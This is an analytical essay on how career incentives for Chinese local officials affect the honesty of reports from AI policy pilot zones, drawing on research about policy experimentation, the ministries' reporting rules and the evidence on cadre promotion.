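# Career Incentives of Local Officials and the Honesty of AI Policy Pilot Reports

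## What a policy pilot is and how its results reach the central government

A policy pilot is a trial of a rule, institution or public programme in some places before a government decides whether to use it more widely. Many governments run pilots, but China has done so on an unusual scale since 1980. Chinese officials call the usual form *shidian*, or "experimentation point". An AI policy pilot tests a rule for artificial intelligence, a way of overseeing it, or its use by public bodies. For example, a city might test a rule requiring online platforms to label AI-generated images, or a model that selects benefit claims for fraud checks.

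The local officials who run a pilot normally also report its results to higher levels of government, which decide on the officials' careers. If a successful pilot earns its organiser a promotion, the organiser's report may be less reliable, but it still has some value because the reward also motivates officials to work at the pilot. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, describes this trade-off in a summary of work by the economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang. A central government needs incentives that motivate local politicians, but those incentives distort what it learns if they grow stronger during the trial.

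### From point to surface

The four levels of Chinese government that matter here are, from highest to lowest, the centre, the provinces, the prefectures, and the counties and urban districts. The centre consists of the State Council, which is the cabinet, and its ministries and commissions. A "city" in a pilot programme is usually a prefecture, which includes several counties and much countryside. Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing are exceptions because they rank as provinces.

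Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, reconstructed the usual procedure for policy pilots from nearly 20,000 government documents covering 633 pilot programmes. A ministry opens a programme by publishing general guidelines, sometimes co-signed by other ministries or the State Council. It then usually assigns the pilot sites, though about 40% of programmes rely at least partly on volunteers. Typically the ministry picks provinces, and each province picks prefectures or counties. Each chosen place then writes its own action plan with the local details. Programmes last 2.25 years on average, often with a second or later wave of sites. Localities report their progress to higher levels of government during the programme, and at the end the ministry either issues a document extending the measure nationwide or issues nothing. The Party calls the expansion from pilot sites to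 the whole country "from point to surface".

Two of their cases show the range. Carbon emission permit trading began in 2011 in five large cities and two provinces, all among the most developed in the country, and became national policy in 2021 after a single wave. A reform giving counties more control over their budgets reached 1,246 counties in more than ten waves, but ended in 2015 without becoming national policy.

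The central government publicises successful pilots by naming some of the sites "demonstration zones" and promoting their experience elsewhere. It explicitly cancels very few of the failed ones, most of which simply stop expanding. Wang and Yang therefore inferred failure from the lack of a national roll-out, and by that measure 46.1% of completed programmes failed. The true rate among all local trials must be higher, since their documents include only trials that already had central backing. A programme can stop because the idea was bad, it cost too much, local politics got in the way or the public objected, but a city that later wants to try something similar usually has no cancellation notice explaining why.

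### Experimentation under hierarchy

Policy piloting predates the economic reforms that made it famous. In the 1940s the Communist Party wanted to redistribute land but lacked the capacity to do so everywhere at once, so it worked region by region and adjusted its approach along the way. At that time, localities mostly copied a model that the leadership had already worked out. In the 1980s and 1990s Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun, who led the reforms, made piloting a core principle of policymaking and let localities decide much more of the policy content.

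The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann gave this system the name scholars now use for it. His *Experimentation under Hierarchy* (2008) defines it as a way of generating policy that legitimises local initiative while ultimate control stays at the top. Localities devise policies within limits that the centre sets, and a local policy becomes national only when the centre adopts it.

Heilmann's main case is the reform of state-owned enterprises. From 1978 to the mid-1990s, successive pilots adjusted bonuses, finances and corporate forms but left the firms' protected position unchanged. Much of this was waste if judged on economic efficiency alone. But Heilmann credits the pilots with changing how managers and bureaucrats thought, and so preparing the deeper reforms around the time of the Asian financial crisis. A pilot can evidently be useful to a government even when its measured results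 are poor or meaningless, which helps to explain why governments keep running pilots whose reports they have reason to doubt.

In a companion article, *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, Heilmann (2008) finds that pilots stimulated learning and growth in sectors where political elites stood to gain from new business activity. They largely failed to provide social goods, which in Heilmann's view would have needed active supervision by society and strict enforcement by the centre. Among AI pilots, a subsidy for local AI firms looks like the first group, while a safeguard for people whom a fraud model wrongly accuses looks much more like the second. Heilmann's findings give little reason for optimism about such safeguards.

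The central government can also steer localities because it alone recognises a pilot as "successful", as Heffer and Schubert (2023) point out in *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*. The auctioning of state firms in Shunde, in southern China, was much disputed locally but became national policy after the centre recognised it. The centre halted electoral pilots in Sichuan despite their wide popular support. "Successful" is therefore partly a political status, which a city can earn without a finding that its pilot worked.

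Heilmann described the decades up to 2008, and the pressure on localities has grown since. Heffer and Schubert argue that under Xi Jinping, local officials risk punishment both for not experimenting and for missing a pilot's targets. These officials therefore cannot easily decline a pilot or report that it fell short.

It is harder to tell whether China now experiments more or less, because the counts measure different things. Heffer and Schubert found that a rising share of regulations from ten cities between 2010 and 2019 authorised pilots, called for them or built on them. But in Wang and Yang's data, the number of new centrally launched programmes peaked at 76 in 2013 and fell by nearly half by 2020. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) draws on millions of policy documents and finds that the turn to central control after 2013 reduced local adaptation. These results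 are compatible, because cities may be issuing more documents about pilots while having less room to vary what they try.

### Finding out, showing how, winning support

Whether a favourable report is a problem depends on what the pilot is for. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences*, studied three English health and social care programmes and distinguished four purposes: experiment, early implementation, demonstration and learning how to operate a policy. They also describe the use of pilots for persuasion. These five uses can be grouped into three by what a pilot's report has to do: find out whether a measure works, show others how to carry it out, or win support for it.

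A pilot meant to find out whether a measure works starts from real uncertainty, and its report has value only if it would have read differently had the measure failed. As an invented example, suppose a ministry gives a measure an even chance of working, and cities report success 90 times in 100 when a measure works and 20 times in 100 when it does not. One favourable report should then raise the ministry's estimate from 50% to about 82%. If career pressure leads cities to report success 85 times in 100 when a measure does not work, the same report should raise the estimate only to about 51%. Even ten favourable reports out of ten, from cities that reach their conclusions independently, should raise it only to about 64%, so a programme whose sites all report success may have found out almost nothing.

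For a demonstration the position is nearly the reverse. A demonstration is a showcase of something that its sponsors already judge good, and they want others to copy it. They choose the most capable places on purpose, "like the expert chef doing a cooking demonstration", as Ettelt and colleagues put it. Nobody asks the chef how often the dish fails. Reporting success is close to being the task itself, and officials who send up a success-only report from a demonstration site have done roughly what their superiors asked of them. (They may still mislead the cities that copy them, if they leave out what it cost.)

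Some pilots serve to win public support. Zhu and Wang, in *Policy Experimentation as Communication with the Public*, examined Chinese pension pilots of the 2000s, which made employees alone responsible for paying into their individual accounts, at 8% of salary. They compared surveys from 2004 and 2009, with over 5,000 residents in eight pilot provinces and twelve others, and found that the pilots made people more willing to accept individual responsibility for pensions. They argue that, for this purpose, choosing sites at random is not particularly important, and a government may sensibly begin where residents object least. They also warn that local news may exaggerate a new policy's benefits. Newspapers covering the pension pilots stressed the state's generosity while the reform was asking individuals to pay. Heavy coverage raised political trust in the short run but threatened the government's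 credibility later. Zhu and Wang measured public acceptance, which does not show whether a pension scheme is sound.

Most pilots mix these purposes, and problems arise when the people involved have different purposes in mind. One of the English programmes, the Whole System Demonstrators, tested equipment for monitoring patients at home in a randomised trial with more than 6,000 participants. Some local managers had applied believing they would be showing others how to do this. Meanwhile the Department of Health was paying for a network to encourage local health services to invest in the same equipment.

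A pilot's purpose can also change midway. In another programme, thirteen English councils were trialling personal budgets for people in social care, again with random assignment. Less than a year in, a new minister announced that the budgets would soon be national policy. The councils then had to prepare for the roll-out while explaining to the control group why they could not yet have a budget. Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015) conclude in *Policy experiments*, a second article on the same programmes, that officials expected the trials to confirm the policy's direction. Officials can have this expectation even when no one's promotion depends on the results.

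Data from China give a rough measure of how often the decision to adopt a policy comes before its pilot. In 30.7% of Wang and Yang's programmes, the central government set a detailed timetable for national roll-out before the pilot began. Of these, 62.0% became national policy, compared with 36.2% of those without a timetable. These two shares do not average out to the 53.9% success rate for completed programmes, probably because they count about a hundred unfinished programmes as not adopted. Some of the gap between the two shares may arise because better ideas are more likely to get timetables. But a city that joins a programme with a published roll-out date can reasonably conclude that the ministry is not waiting to learn whether the measure works.

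### Negative findings and inflated results

A negative finding is a result showing that a measure did not work, did harm, or cost more than it was worth, or that the evidence does not allow a judgement. In the fraud model example, inspectors in one city might check the 1,000 claims the model ranks as most suspicious and find no more fraud than among 1,000 claims they had picked themselves. The model might delay payments to honest claimants, or recover less money than the city pays for it. Or the city might have kept no record of how inspectors did without the model, so nobody can tell whether it helped. That last finding is easy to leave out of a report because nothing visibly went wrong, but a ministry about to spend money nationally needs to know it as much as the others.

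An inflated result is a reported effect larger than the measure would have in ordinary places under ordinary effort, whether or not any number is false. Suppose the city puts its most experienced inspectors on the flagged claims during the trial, and they uncover 90 frauds. In a typical city with its usual staff, the same model would lead to 50. The figure of 90 is accurate, but a ministry that plans on it will expect too much from the model elsewhere. If inspectors in that typical city would have found 60 by their own judgement, the inflated result also hides the fact that the model does worse than they do. The journal version of *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2025) reports that most Chinese pilots ran in favourable places and drew effort that local politicians did not repeat at national roll-out.

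### Who appoints whom

The Communist Party committee at each level generally chooses the leading officials one level down. The centre chooses provincial leaders, provinces choose prefectural leaders, and prefectures choose county leaders. So when a ministry launches an AI pilot in a city, the province, not the ministry, appoints the mayor who carries it out, and the province may well have put that city forward.

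The levels of government between the pilot site and the centre also have an interest in a favourable account. Meng, Fang and Zhang's (2026) Chinese-language study of how local pilots gain national status, *政策“先行先试”何以走向“升级再试”*, follows one urban district that began building an innovation belt around its universities in 2013. The record was mixed. Firms that the district had subsidised moved out once they grew, and in 2020 a project for a "data intelligence town" lost its official listing because it was behind schedule and lacked a distinct industry. The district still won a place among the first national-level innovation districts in 2022.

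It did so by presenting its achievements and matching its plans to national strategy, with the city and the province pushing from above. The city did not want the place to go to a rival, and the province had its own innovation programme that stood to benefit. Meng and colleagues regard the outcome as a healthy combination of local trial and central design. They studied a single case and could not interview central officials, so it is unclear how much the ministry knew about the failures. But the city and the province, which were best placed to report them, had little reason to do so.

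Bad news can be lost at several points on its way to the central government. Programme rules determine what a city must report and whether anyone asks about failure, and career rewards influence what its leaders want to report. The choice of site and the effort spent there affect the result itself, before anyone records a figure. Officials or firms may then record the figures faithfully or falsify them, and provincial or ministry summaries may leave out the report's caveats. A remedy therefore has to address the point where the information is lost. An audit catches false numbers but does not correct a result inflated by site choice or extra effort. Careful comparison with similar places that did not adopt the measure does not help if a provincial office has cut a failure from its summary.

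## What China's AI pilot programmes require cities to report

The rules on what cities in China's AI pilots must report are short and mostly public. In 2019 the Ministry of Science and Technology began naming AI pilot zones, cities or counties with a standing mandate to try out a set of policies. It set their terms that August in its *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2019).

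The ministry gave the zones four tasks:

- demonstrate AI in fields such as manufacturing, medical care, government affairs and security;
- run policy experiments on matters including data protection, security management, intellectual property and taxes;
- carry out social experiments, which record what AI does to people's behaviour, jobs and incomes;
- build computing centres, networks and other infrastructure.

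These tasks can fail in different ways. A trial of a data protection rule can show that the rule does not protect anyone, and a social experiment can show that AI has cost people their jobs. A computing centre can be late or too expensive, but a ministry learns nothing from this about how to regulate AI. The policy experiments are also meant to promote AI, since the ministry describes their purpose as an institutional environment "conducive to AI innovation and development". A city could still run an honest trial of a strict safety rule, but a finding that the rule prevented harm and slowed firms down would not fit that purpose well.

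In September 2020 the ministry replaced this text with a revised version of the *Guidelines* (2020). The zones were still meant for demonstrations, policy tests and social experiments, and the ministry still planned about 20 of them by 2023. But they now had to concentrate on major problems in AI science and commercialisation, and to bring technology, industry and finance together. The revision also added a "smart society" and better governance to the aims. The reporting terms described below are from the 2019 version, which was in force while the first eleven zones were starting up.

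### What a city needs before it can apply

A city must already have a strong AI sector to qualify. The ministry wants universities with AI institutes, a core AI industry above 5 billion yuan (about $700 million at the time) and related industries above 20 billion. In principle the city should also have a national high-tech zone or its equivalent. The local government must have published an AI plan, created special funds for AI and set up a body to promote it.

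This positive site selection inflates results on its own, but the conditions also affect what a city will want to report. By the time a city applies, its leaders have put public money and a published plan behind AI, so a report that AI did not help would reflect on their own decision. The conditions do not require a city to have records of how its services performed before AI, or staff or an outside body to evaluate the results.

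The application is a "construction plan" setting out the city's starting conditions, goals and intended work. The provincial government reviews it, and the ministry then convenes experts from two national AI advisory committees, universities, research institutes and companies to examine it. The guidelines do not provide for experts at any other stage, and they assign no comparable group to examine what the city achieved.

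Beijing and Shanghai received their zones before the ministry published these conditions. *The timeline and key priorities*, an appendix to a preprint on the zones, dates the Beijing zone to 20 February 2019 and the Shanghai zone to 22 May. The ministry told Beijing to highlight its "high-end and leading role" in the letter approving its zone, according to a summary by the legal publisher LexisNexis.

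### What the city sends back

Before the end of each December, the local government must write a summary of the zone's work. The provincial science department reviews the summary, and the ministry receives it. The ministry did not specify what the summary must contain or require anyone to publish it. The reviewer is not neutral, because the province endorsed the zone's application and the same guidelines require it to lead and guide the zone. In Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing, which rank as provinces, the reviewer is the city's own science department.

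The ministry also promised to assess the zones "in due course". It gave no date or criteria, did not say who would carry out the assessment or whether anyone outside government would see it, and included no procedure for revoking the status of a zone that did badly.

The clauses on good news are more definite. Every zone must propose policy measures and practices that other places can adopt, and the ministry commits to refining them and presenting them as a national example. A separate clause requires new results and breakthroughs to be publicised "promptly".

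The city with the fraud model can list it in its yearly summary as a new use of AI, propose it for copying elsewhere and publicise the launch. If its inspectors then discover that the model finds no more fraud than they do, the city has no duty to report this. The inspectors may never discover it, because the city also had no duty to state beforehand what result would count as failure or to compare the flagged claims with similar claims checked in the old way.

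The yearly summary has no prescribed contents, so an honest official could still describe a failure in it. But the ministry never asked every city the same question about failures, so when a summary mentions none, it cannot tell whether the city had none or left one out. If the ministry did ask, a city with a failed project would have to disclose it or give a false answer, and lying is riskier for officials than omitting something.

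### The targets that cities set for themselves

The ministry left the measures open, so the cities set their own. In June 2020, Chongqing published its implementation plan for the zone (2020), with goals for 2022. The city aimed for a core AI industry above 50 billion yuan, at least 500 high-tech AI firms, 300 core patents and their applications, 30 "application scenarios" (settings in which AI is in use) and 10 showcase projects. Its goals for rules were vaguer, and it could meet them by publishing documents. It would issue policies on data sharing, privacy and support for firms, and build a first framework of AI ethics and regulation.

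The problem is clearest in the scenarios because many of them concern public services. One of Chongqing's projects is a police-run "traffic brain" that uses machine learning and facial recognition to help manage the city. It would count towards the 30 scenarios once it was built, whether or not it shortened journeys.

The city's science bureau leads the assessment of the zone, with help from the municipal development and reform commission. The same bureau leads eight of the plan's 23 main tasks, including all four on policy, talent and cooperation. It also leads the publicity work, continuously announcing major progress and finding "highlights" to build a brand. Under the ministry's guidelines, it reviews the yearly summary too. An official there who reported a failure upwards would have to contradict the bureau's own press releases.

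Nanjing wrote a similar plan in 2022 for a different programme, the AI "pioneer zones" of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The city aimed to have more than 50 billion yuan in core AI revenue, 100 key firms and 100 benchmark scenarios that other places could copy by 2025. It therefore set a target for replicable scenarios before anyone had tried to replicate one. It also planned to create a "Nanjing model" for national AI development in 2024. The city would regularly send the ministry information on the zone's development and "experience cases". Under its own assessment system, it breaks the plan into tasks, gives each a responsible department and a deadline, and appraises performance against them.

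Nanjing's plan does contain rules worth testing. The city would apply strict controls in advance to AI in high-risk areas such as national security and social stability, and lighter supervision, mostly during and after use, to everyday consumer services. It would also tolerate errors in very new products during their trial. This leniency applies to products and is separate from the Chinese rules that spare officials punishment for honest mistakes. National rule-makers need to know whether lighter supervision lets more harm through, and the city could find out by counting complaints, accidents and refunds under each approach. The plan sets many numerical targets, but none of them covers these outcomes.

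A numerical target with a deadline, such as 50 billion yuan, is a pre-stated criterion that a city can visibly miss, so it is better than no target. But it measures growth that might have happened anyway. To take invented figures, suppose a city's AI industry is worth 20 billion yuan and the industry grows by 35% a year across the country. After three years the city's industry would be worth about 49 billion without any zone. If the city then reports 50 billion, the zone has added only about 1 billion, which is not visible from the headline figure. A city could also miss its target in a national slump even though its policies were good. Separating the effect of a zone from national trends would require a comparison group, such as similar cities without a zone, and neither Chongqing nor Nanjing planned for one.

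Cities can also influence how the AI industry is defined. Nanjing planned to research a statistical classification for the industry, and one of the responsible departments was the industry bureau, which was also working towards the 50 billion target. Cities need some such definition because AI is hard to separate from ordinary software, but a city that writes its own can reach its target partly by defining AI broadly.

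### Social experiments

Of the tasks in the 2019 guidelines, the social experiments are the most likely to produce negative findings. The ministry asked for long-term, multidisciplinary studies with "objective records and scientific assessments" of AI's effects on individuals, organisations, the structure of employment and incomes. Such a study could find that an AI system made a public service faster while pushing its older clerks into worse-paid work. But cities do not have to include the findings in their yearly summaries, and the ministry did not promise to consult the findings before presenting a practice as a national example.

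Chongqing's plan puts the social experiments in a paragraph headed "create a good atmosphere", together with media publicity, science outreach and AI training for officials. The science bureau leads this work with the Party's publicity department, the justice bureau and the local science association. The list leaves out the statistics and employment departments, which presumably hold the data on jobs and pay. The plan also asks one district, Liangjiang New Area, to explore social experiments along with policy trials. It sets no number of studies, duration or budget. Without a target, officials are under no pressure to produce a certain result, but they also don't have to answer for it if the studies never start.

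The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has a separate programme with other ministries called the national bases for intelligent social governance experiments. These bases could supply what the pilot zones lack if the people who run them follow the same residents or workers for years and publish the results for those who ended up worse off.

Cities subsidise the testing of AI products. A collection of local policies compiled for firms by the Sibaide Industrial Policy Research Institute (斯百德产业政策研究院, 2022) includes measures from Beijing's Zhongguancun Science City in support of the Beijing zone. The district refunds up to 30% of what a company spends on testing its AI products, including third-party testers' fees, to a maximum of 3 million yuan. It also supports outside bodies that write testing standards. These cities therefore have the capacity to test AI, but the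 subsidised tests check whether a firm's product works, which doesn't show whether the rules governing it protect people.

Several years after China opened its first AI pilot zones, the Chinese scholar Xu argued in *Experimentalist Governance* that the country still needed to build a system of AI governance around experiments. The system would include channels for exchanging information, protection of people's rights and exemption from liability.

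### The programmes as of December 2026

The ministry created seven zones in 2019 and four more in March 2020, according to *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. By December 2021 there were 17, according to a vice-minister cited in Xinhua's *17 AI pilot zones built in China* (2021). Sixteen are cities, and one, Deqing, is a county.

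The industry ministry began its pioneer zones with Shanghai, Shenzhen and Jinan. It then added Beijing, Tianjin, Hangzhou, Guangzhou and Chengdu, China Banking News reported, and Nanjing had joined by the end of 2022. The zones emphasise industry. According to Xinhua Silk Road, for example, the Chengdu zone focuses on medicine and finance, two sectors in which the city is strong.

The first eight pioneer zones are all in cities that also have a pilot zone from the science ministry. These cities can report the same new firms and revenue to both ministries, and neither ministry can tell how much its own programme contributed. Chongqing has a similar overlap because it was building a national pilot zone for the digital economy at the same time as its AI zone.

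More recent programmes have other organisers, as the table shows.

| Programme | Sites | What is on trial | Who judges it, and by what measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science ministry's AI pilot zones | 17 in December 2021 | Industry growth, showcases and some rules | The city, by its own targets; the ministry "in due course", by no stated measure |
| Industry ministry's AI pioneer zones | At least 9 by the end of 2022 | Mainly the use of AI in industry | In Nanjing, the city, by completion of tasks |
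| National AI application pilot bases | More than 30 in December 2026 | Technical solutions for firms | Not stated in Xinhua's account |
| Pilot cities for AI in urban governance | Planned in December 2026 | AI in running cities and public services | Not stated in Xinhua's account |

Published ministry assessments of individual zones are hard to find, as are cases of a city losing its status. This is weak evidence that neither has happened, because ministries can assess cities in internal documents and let a title lapse without announcing it. Academics have also studied the zones from outside. For instance, *Impact of national new generation artificial intelligence innovation and development pilot zones* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined whether new firms entered "future industries". Such studies can supply the comparison that the cities' own plans lack, although firm entry again measures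 industry rather than whether a rule works.

In the name of the pilot bases, "pilot" translates *zhongshi*, the intermediate trial between a laboratory prototype and full production, not *shidian*, the trial of a policy. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) describes bases that open up places to use AI, validate solutions and turn the outcomes into standards. An engineer at such a base can discover that a product does not work, and the firms involved have a commercial reason to act on that finding. But a base can also promise success in advance. The technical lead at the Jinan base, which the industrial internet company Inspur Yunzhou is building, said the base would complete 20 demonstration scenarios and form a replicable model.

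The same article gives the figure that officials now use to describe progress. According to the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, AI has reached more than 80% of key industries, as measured by its "penetration rate". This rate measures how far AI has spread, not whether it helped. In the article, Zhu Keli, the founding dean of the China Institute of New Economy, warns that many earlier applications remained sample projects, and that education, healthcare and public governance should avoid rushing in and putting concepts ahead of practical results. The state news agency has therefore published the concern about showcases, even if the reporting rules do not address it.

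The next pilots will be in public governance. *China seeks to empower urban governance with AI* (Xinhua, 2026) describes guidelines on using AI to run cities, which authorities led by the Ministry of Housing and Urban-Rural Development released on 2 December 2026. The guidelines cover urban renewal, the supervision of construction, housing and municipal facilities. The government wants flagship projects and "replicable" models by 2030, and encourages the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou to go first. It also encourages local governments to seek venture and private capital, which would give investors an interest in good results too.

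The same account mentions a 2025 State Council document that says use of AI agents, smart devices and related applications could pass 90% by 2030. The 2030 goals are looser than the roll-out timetables in Wang and Yang's data, but they have a similar effect on what a city chooses to report. If a city's AI system for housing inspections fails in 2028, the city will have to report the failure to a government that has already announced its 2030 goals. The housing ministry has not yet set up its pilot cities, so it can still require them to report such failures.

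## Why a successful pilot helps a career and a failed one does not

Even when a ministry asks cities about failures, it depends on what local officials tell it. A mayor's most important reader is the provincial Party committee, which chooses the mayor's next post and learns about the pilot mainly from the city itself. Researchers have debated for twenty years how much results affect these appointments. Most of the debate is about economic growth rather than pilots, but it helps show what an official gains from a good report.

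### How superiors assess local leaders

Cadre evaluation, in which superiors in the Chinese party-state score officials, starts from targets that each level of government sets for the one below. Baotou's "AI+" plan of May 2026 is typical. The city wrote it to carry out a State Council document and a plan by its region, Inner Mongolia, and addressed it to its own counties, districts and departments.

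At the year-end assessment, according to Su and Tao's *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (2024), the Party's organisation department, which handles personnel, calls together a leader's colleagues and immediate subordinates and gives them a sheet of the leader's results. They grade the leader on virtue, ability, diligence, achievement and integrity, and the Party committee one level up decides the final rating. Scholars disagree about how much the results count. Zeng and Zhou, in *Mayors' Promotion Incentives and Subnational-level GDP Manipulation in China* (2023), write that work achievements carry over 60% of the weight under a 1993 national policy, with local growth as the usual measure. Su and Tao answer that achievement is one of five categories and that the grades are opinions.

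Some places do use points. In 2017 Laiwu, a district in Shandong province, scored the leaders of its townships out of 1,000. Construction projects were worth 100 points, attracting businesses and investment another 100, and fiscal revenue 80. "Reform and innovation" was worth 40 and technological innovation 10, while Party-building and related political work was worth 230. No indicator rewarded accurate reporting. If a township had tried out an AI service, it could have earned more points from the supplier opening an office there than from learning that the service did not work.

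Bad ratings have clearer consequences than good ones. Su and Tao found no rule that makes a high rating a condition for promotion, and organisation department officials have admitted that they largely disregard the ratings when they choose provincial leaders. But a candidate for a higher post is ruled out if fewer than two-thirds of the voters choose "excellent" or "competent", and a leader may lose the job if more than a third choose "incompetent". A serious failure in some fields, such as workplace safety or pollution, disqualifies a leader whatever the other scores. Very few officials fail, however. In Gansu's 2021 assessment, only 1% of 2,038 leading officials counted as unqualified.

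The vote could discourage leaders from reporting honestly on pilots in particular. The people who vote on a city leader include the heads of the departments that run the city's pilots, and a leader who reports that one of those departments wasted its budget may need that department head's vote in December.

Leaders also have little time. Zeng and Zhou write that officials of mayoral rank cannot rise to the vice-provincial level after age 57, and that the average mayor stays in office for about three years of a formal five-year term. A mayor who takes over a city at 54 therefore has roughly one posting to build a record. Since the average pilot programme is shorter than a posting, a favourable report can arrive before the mayor leaves, while a problem that takes five years to appear falls to a successor.

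### The promotion tournament and its critics

The best-known account of what drives local leaders is the promotion tournament, in which officials of the same rank compete to produce economic growth because their superior promotes those whose places grow fastest. Li and Zhou (2005), in *Political turnover and economic performance*, supported this account with the careers of top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995. Leaders were more likely to be promoted, and less likely to lose their posts, when their provinces grew faster. Average growth over a leader's whole time in office mattered more than growth in a single year. Li and Zhou concluded that the central government used its control of appointments to produce growth.

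The idea became extremely influential, but other researchers had trouble reproducing the evidence for it. Su and Tao recount that Tao and colleagues (2010) corrected errors in the data and could not replicate the result. Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) studied rank within the Party's Central Committee from 1982 to 2002 and found no significant reward for growth. They traced advancement to factional ties with top leaders instead.

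In *Complementary Roles of Connections and Performance in Political Selection in China*, Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim argued that connections and performance reinforce each other in promotion. Among provincial leaders from 1993 to 2009, those with higher economic growth were more likely to be promoted, and this link was stronger for leaders who had once worked alongside a top politician. A patron may need a good record to justify promoting a protégé, and a good record may go unnoticed without a patron.

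Su and Tao's own test covers provincial leaders from 1978 to 2020. An able leader may both run a province well and make powerful friends, so comparing different leaders cannot separate the effect of performance from that of connections, a problem earlier studies had left open. Su and Tao therefore compared each leader with himself or herself as power changed hands at the top and old ties gained or lost value. Growth did not improve the chance of promotion in any period, but having worked closely with the paramount leader of the day did.

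Provincial leaders are only a small part of the system, and results vary with rank. In *Does Performance Matter?*, Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) compared provincial, prefectural and county Party secretaries and government heads appointed between 1999 and 2007. Performance counted for more at lower levels, and economic growth had a significant effect on promotion in counties but not in prefectures or provinces. They argue that rulers can safely reward competence in county leaders, who are no threat to them, but want loyalty from provincial leaders.

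The economist Michael Wiebe found a similar pattern, starting from a more sceptical position. In the thesis *Essays in Chinese political economy*, Wiebe found no link between growth and promotion among prefecture leaders. In *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), Wiebe reworked the main papers that had reported such a link and concluded that their results came from data errors or did not survive reasonable changes to the method. Wiebe does find a link for counties, but describes it as a correlation and not strong evidence that competition for promotion causes growth. Local governments may also have pursued growth because they needed tax revenue after a 1994 reform moved much of it to the centre.

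Pang, Keng and Zhang (2023), in *Does Performance Competition Impact China's Leadership Behaviour?*, asked whether competition changes what officials do, not only who gets promoted. If competition for promotion drives officials, Party secretaries in a close race should try harder than those almost sure to win or lose. They ranked prefectures by growth and measured effort by the share of the budget spent on infrastructure and, for later years, by borrowing for investment. From 2000 to 2015, competition made no significant difference to effort. Officials they interviewed said that performance could help a career but had never been the only way up.

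This is good evidence against a simple tournament, but it concerns spending. Building a road takes money and years, while writing a generous paragraph about a pilot takes an afternoon. Competition could therefore affect how favorably officials describe pilots even if it doesn't change road budgets.

### What holds for the officials who run pilots

Most AI pilot zones are prefecture-level cities, where the evidence that growth wins promotion is weak, so we can't assume that a mayor rises because the city reports a larger AI industry. The theory better fits the county and district leaders who do much of the work, although the county data end in 2007. Zeng and Zhou add that new guidelines in 2014 gave less weight to growth and more to environmental protection, loyalty and debt. Of these studies, only Su and Tao's follows officials into 2019, when the AI zones began.

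Separately from the effect of growth, Wang and Yang found that a successful pilot raised its organisers' chances of promotion, while a failed one did not. This finding is the most directly relevant to AI pilots, and it doesn't depend on the promotion tournament being the main force in Chinese politics.

Other research suggests that superiors reward the report itself. *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) examines mayors' enforcement of the one-child policy. Mayors' self-reported performance predicted their promotion, but a measure they could not manipulate did not. Suárez Serrato and colleagues think the government meant to reward merit but underestimated how hard it was to verify. Zeng and Zhou report the same pattern for growth. Official figures predicted mayors' promotion whether or not satellites recorded more night-time light over their cities. This result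 conflicts with Wiebe's null finding for prefectures, perhaps partly because Zeng and Zhou count a move to a more influential post of the same rank as a promotion.

The patronage theory also gives officials a reason to report success. If promotion depends on ties to a patron, an official who reports that the patron's favoured programme has failed embarrasses the one person able to help. The theories differ mainly in the remedy they suggest. In a tournament, the centre could change behaviour by changing how it scores officials, but under patronage this would achieve much less, because the patron's opinion would still decide who is promoted.

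In March 2018 Cangxi, a county in Sichuan, published its reasons for promoting ten officials to leading township posts. Only one notice cited a top rating, but the notices listed achievements with statistics on matters such as farm growth, new businesses and poverty reduction. Su and Tao use the case to show that ratings matter little. It also suggests that an official needs a pilot to produce an achievement that fits such a list. A finding that a fraud model was no better than the existing inspectors would be an unusual entry, even if it saved the province a great deal of money.

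Besides promotion, a pilot can bring a title and funding. An official in the urban district that Meng and colleagues studied told them the district wanted its national title because work would be easier once it had joined the "national team". District staff had struggled to get meetings with the heads of universities that outranked them. The project also received 30 million yuan (about $4 million) in support over three years. Even officials with no hope of promotion, and their staff, would have reason to protect a title and a budget like these.

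### Effort moves to what superiors can see

Evaluation can distort a pilot's report even when no one intends to be dishonest. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) analysed jobs that combine several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In their example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores spends more time on what the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity or creative thinking.

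The same reasoning applies to a pilot. Suppose an official spends t₁ hours on visible results, such as new AI uses, and t₂ hours on finding out whether they work. The career reward is a₁t₁ + a₂t₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the rewards per hour, and the strain on the official depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. The official will spend the next hour wherever the reward is higher, and will willingly do both only if a₁ and a₂ are equal. If superiors reward visible results but not finding out whether they work, a₂ is zero and all the time goes to visible results. Raising a₁ then makes the official work longer, but the ministry learns nothing more.

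A city AI office might have 100 staff-days to divide between launching AI uses and testing them. Each new use takes 20 days to set up and counts towards a target. Comparing the claims flagged by a fraud model with claims checked in the old way takes 40 days and doesn't count towards any target. The office can launch five uses, or launch three and learn whether the fraud model works. The target favours launching five, even if nobody in the office is trying to hide anything.

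Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cares about both measured and unmeasured work may do best to pay a flat salary, because people do some unmeasured work willingly as long as nothing pulls them away from it. For a pilot, that would mean easing the pressure for visible results as well as, or instead of, rewarding candour, though some officials would then do less of everything. The argument is weaker when the tasks help each other. If the comparison improved the next AI use, rewarding uses that work would also encourage the comparison.

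### When it pays to inflate a report

Now suppose that a pilot has failed, the official in charge knows it, and an honest report would leave the official's career where it was. B is the career gain from reported success, P is the penalty if superiors discover the truth, and q is the chance that they do. An inflated report brings B with probability 1 − q and costs P with probability q. An official who thinks only of career therefore inflates it when

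(1 − q)B > qP,

which is the same as q < B/(B + P).

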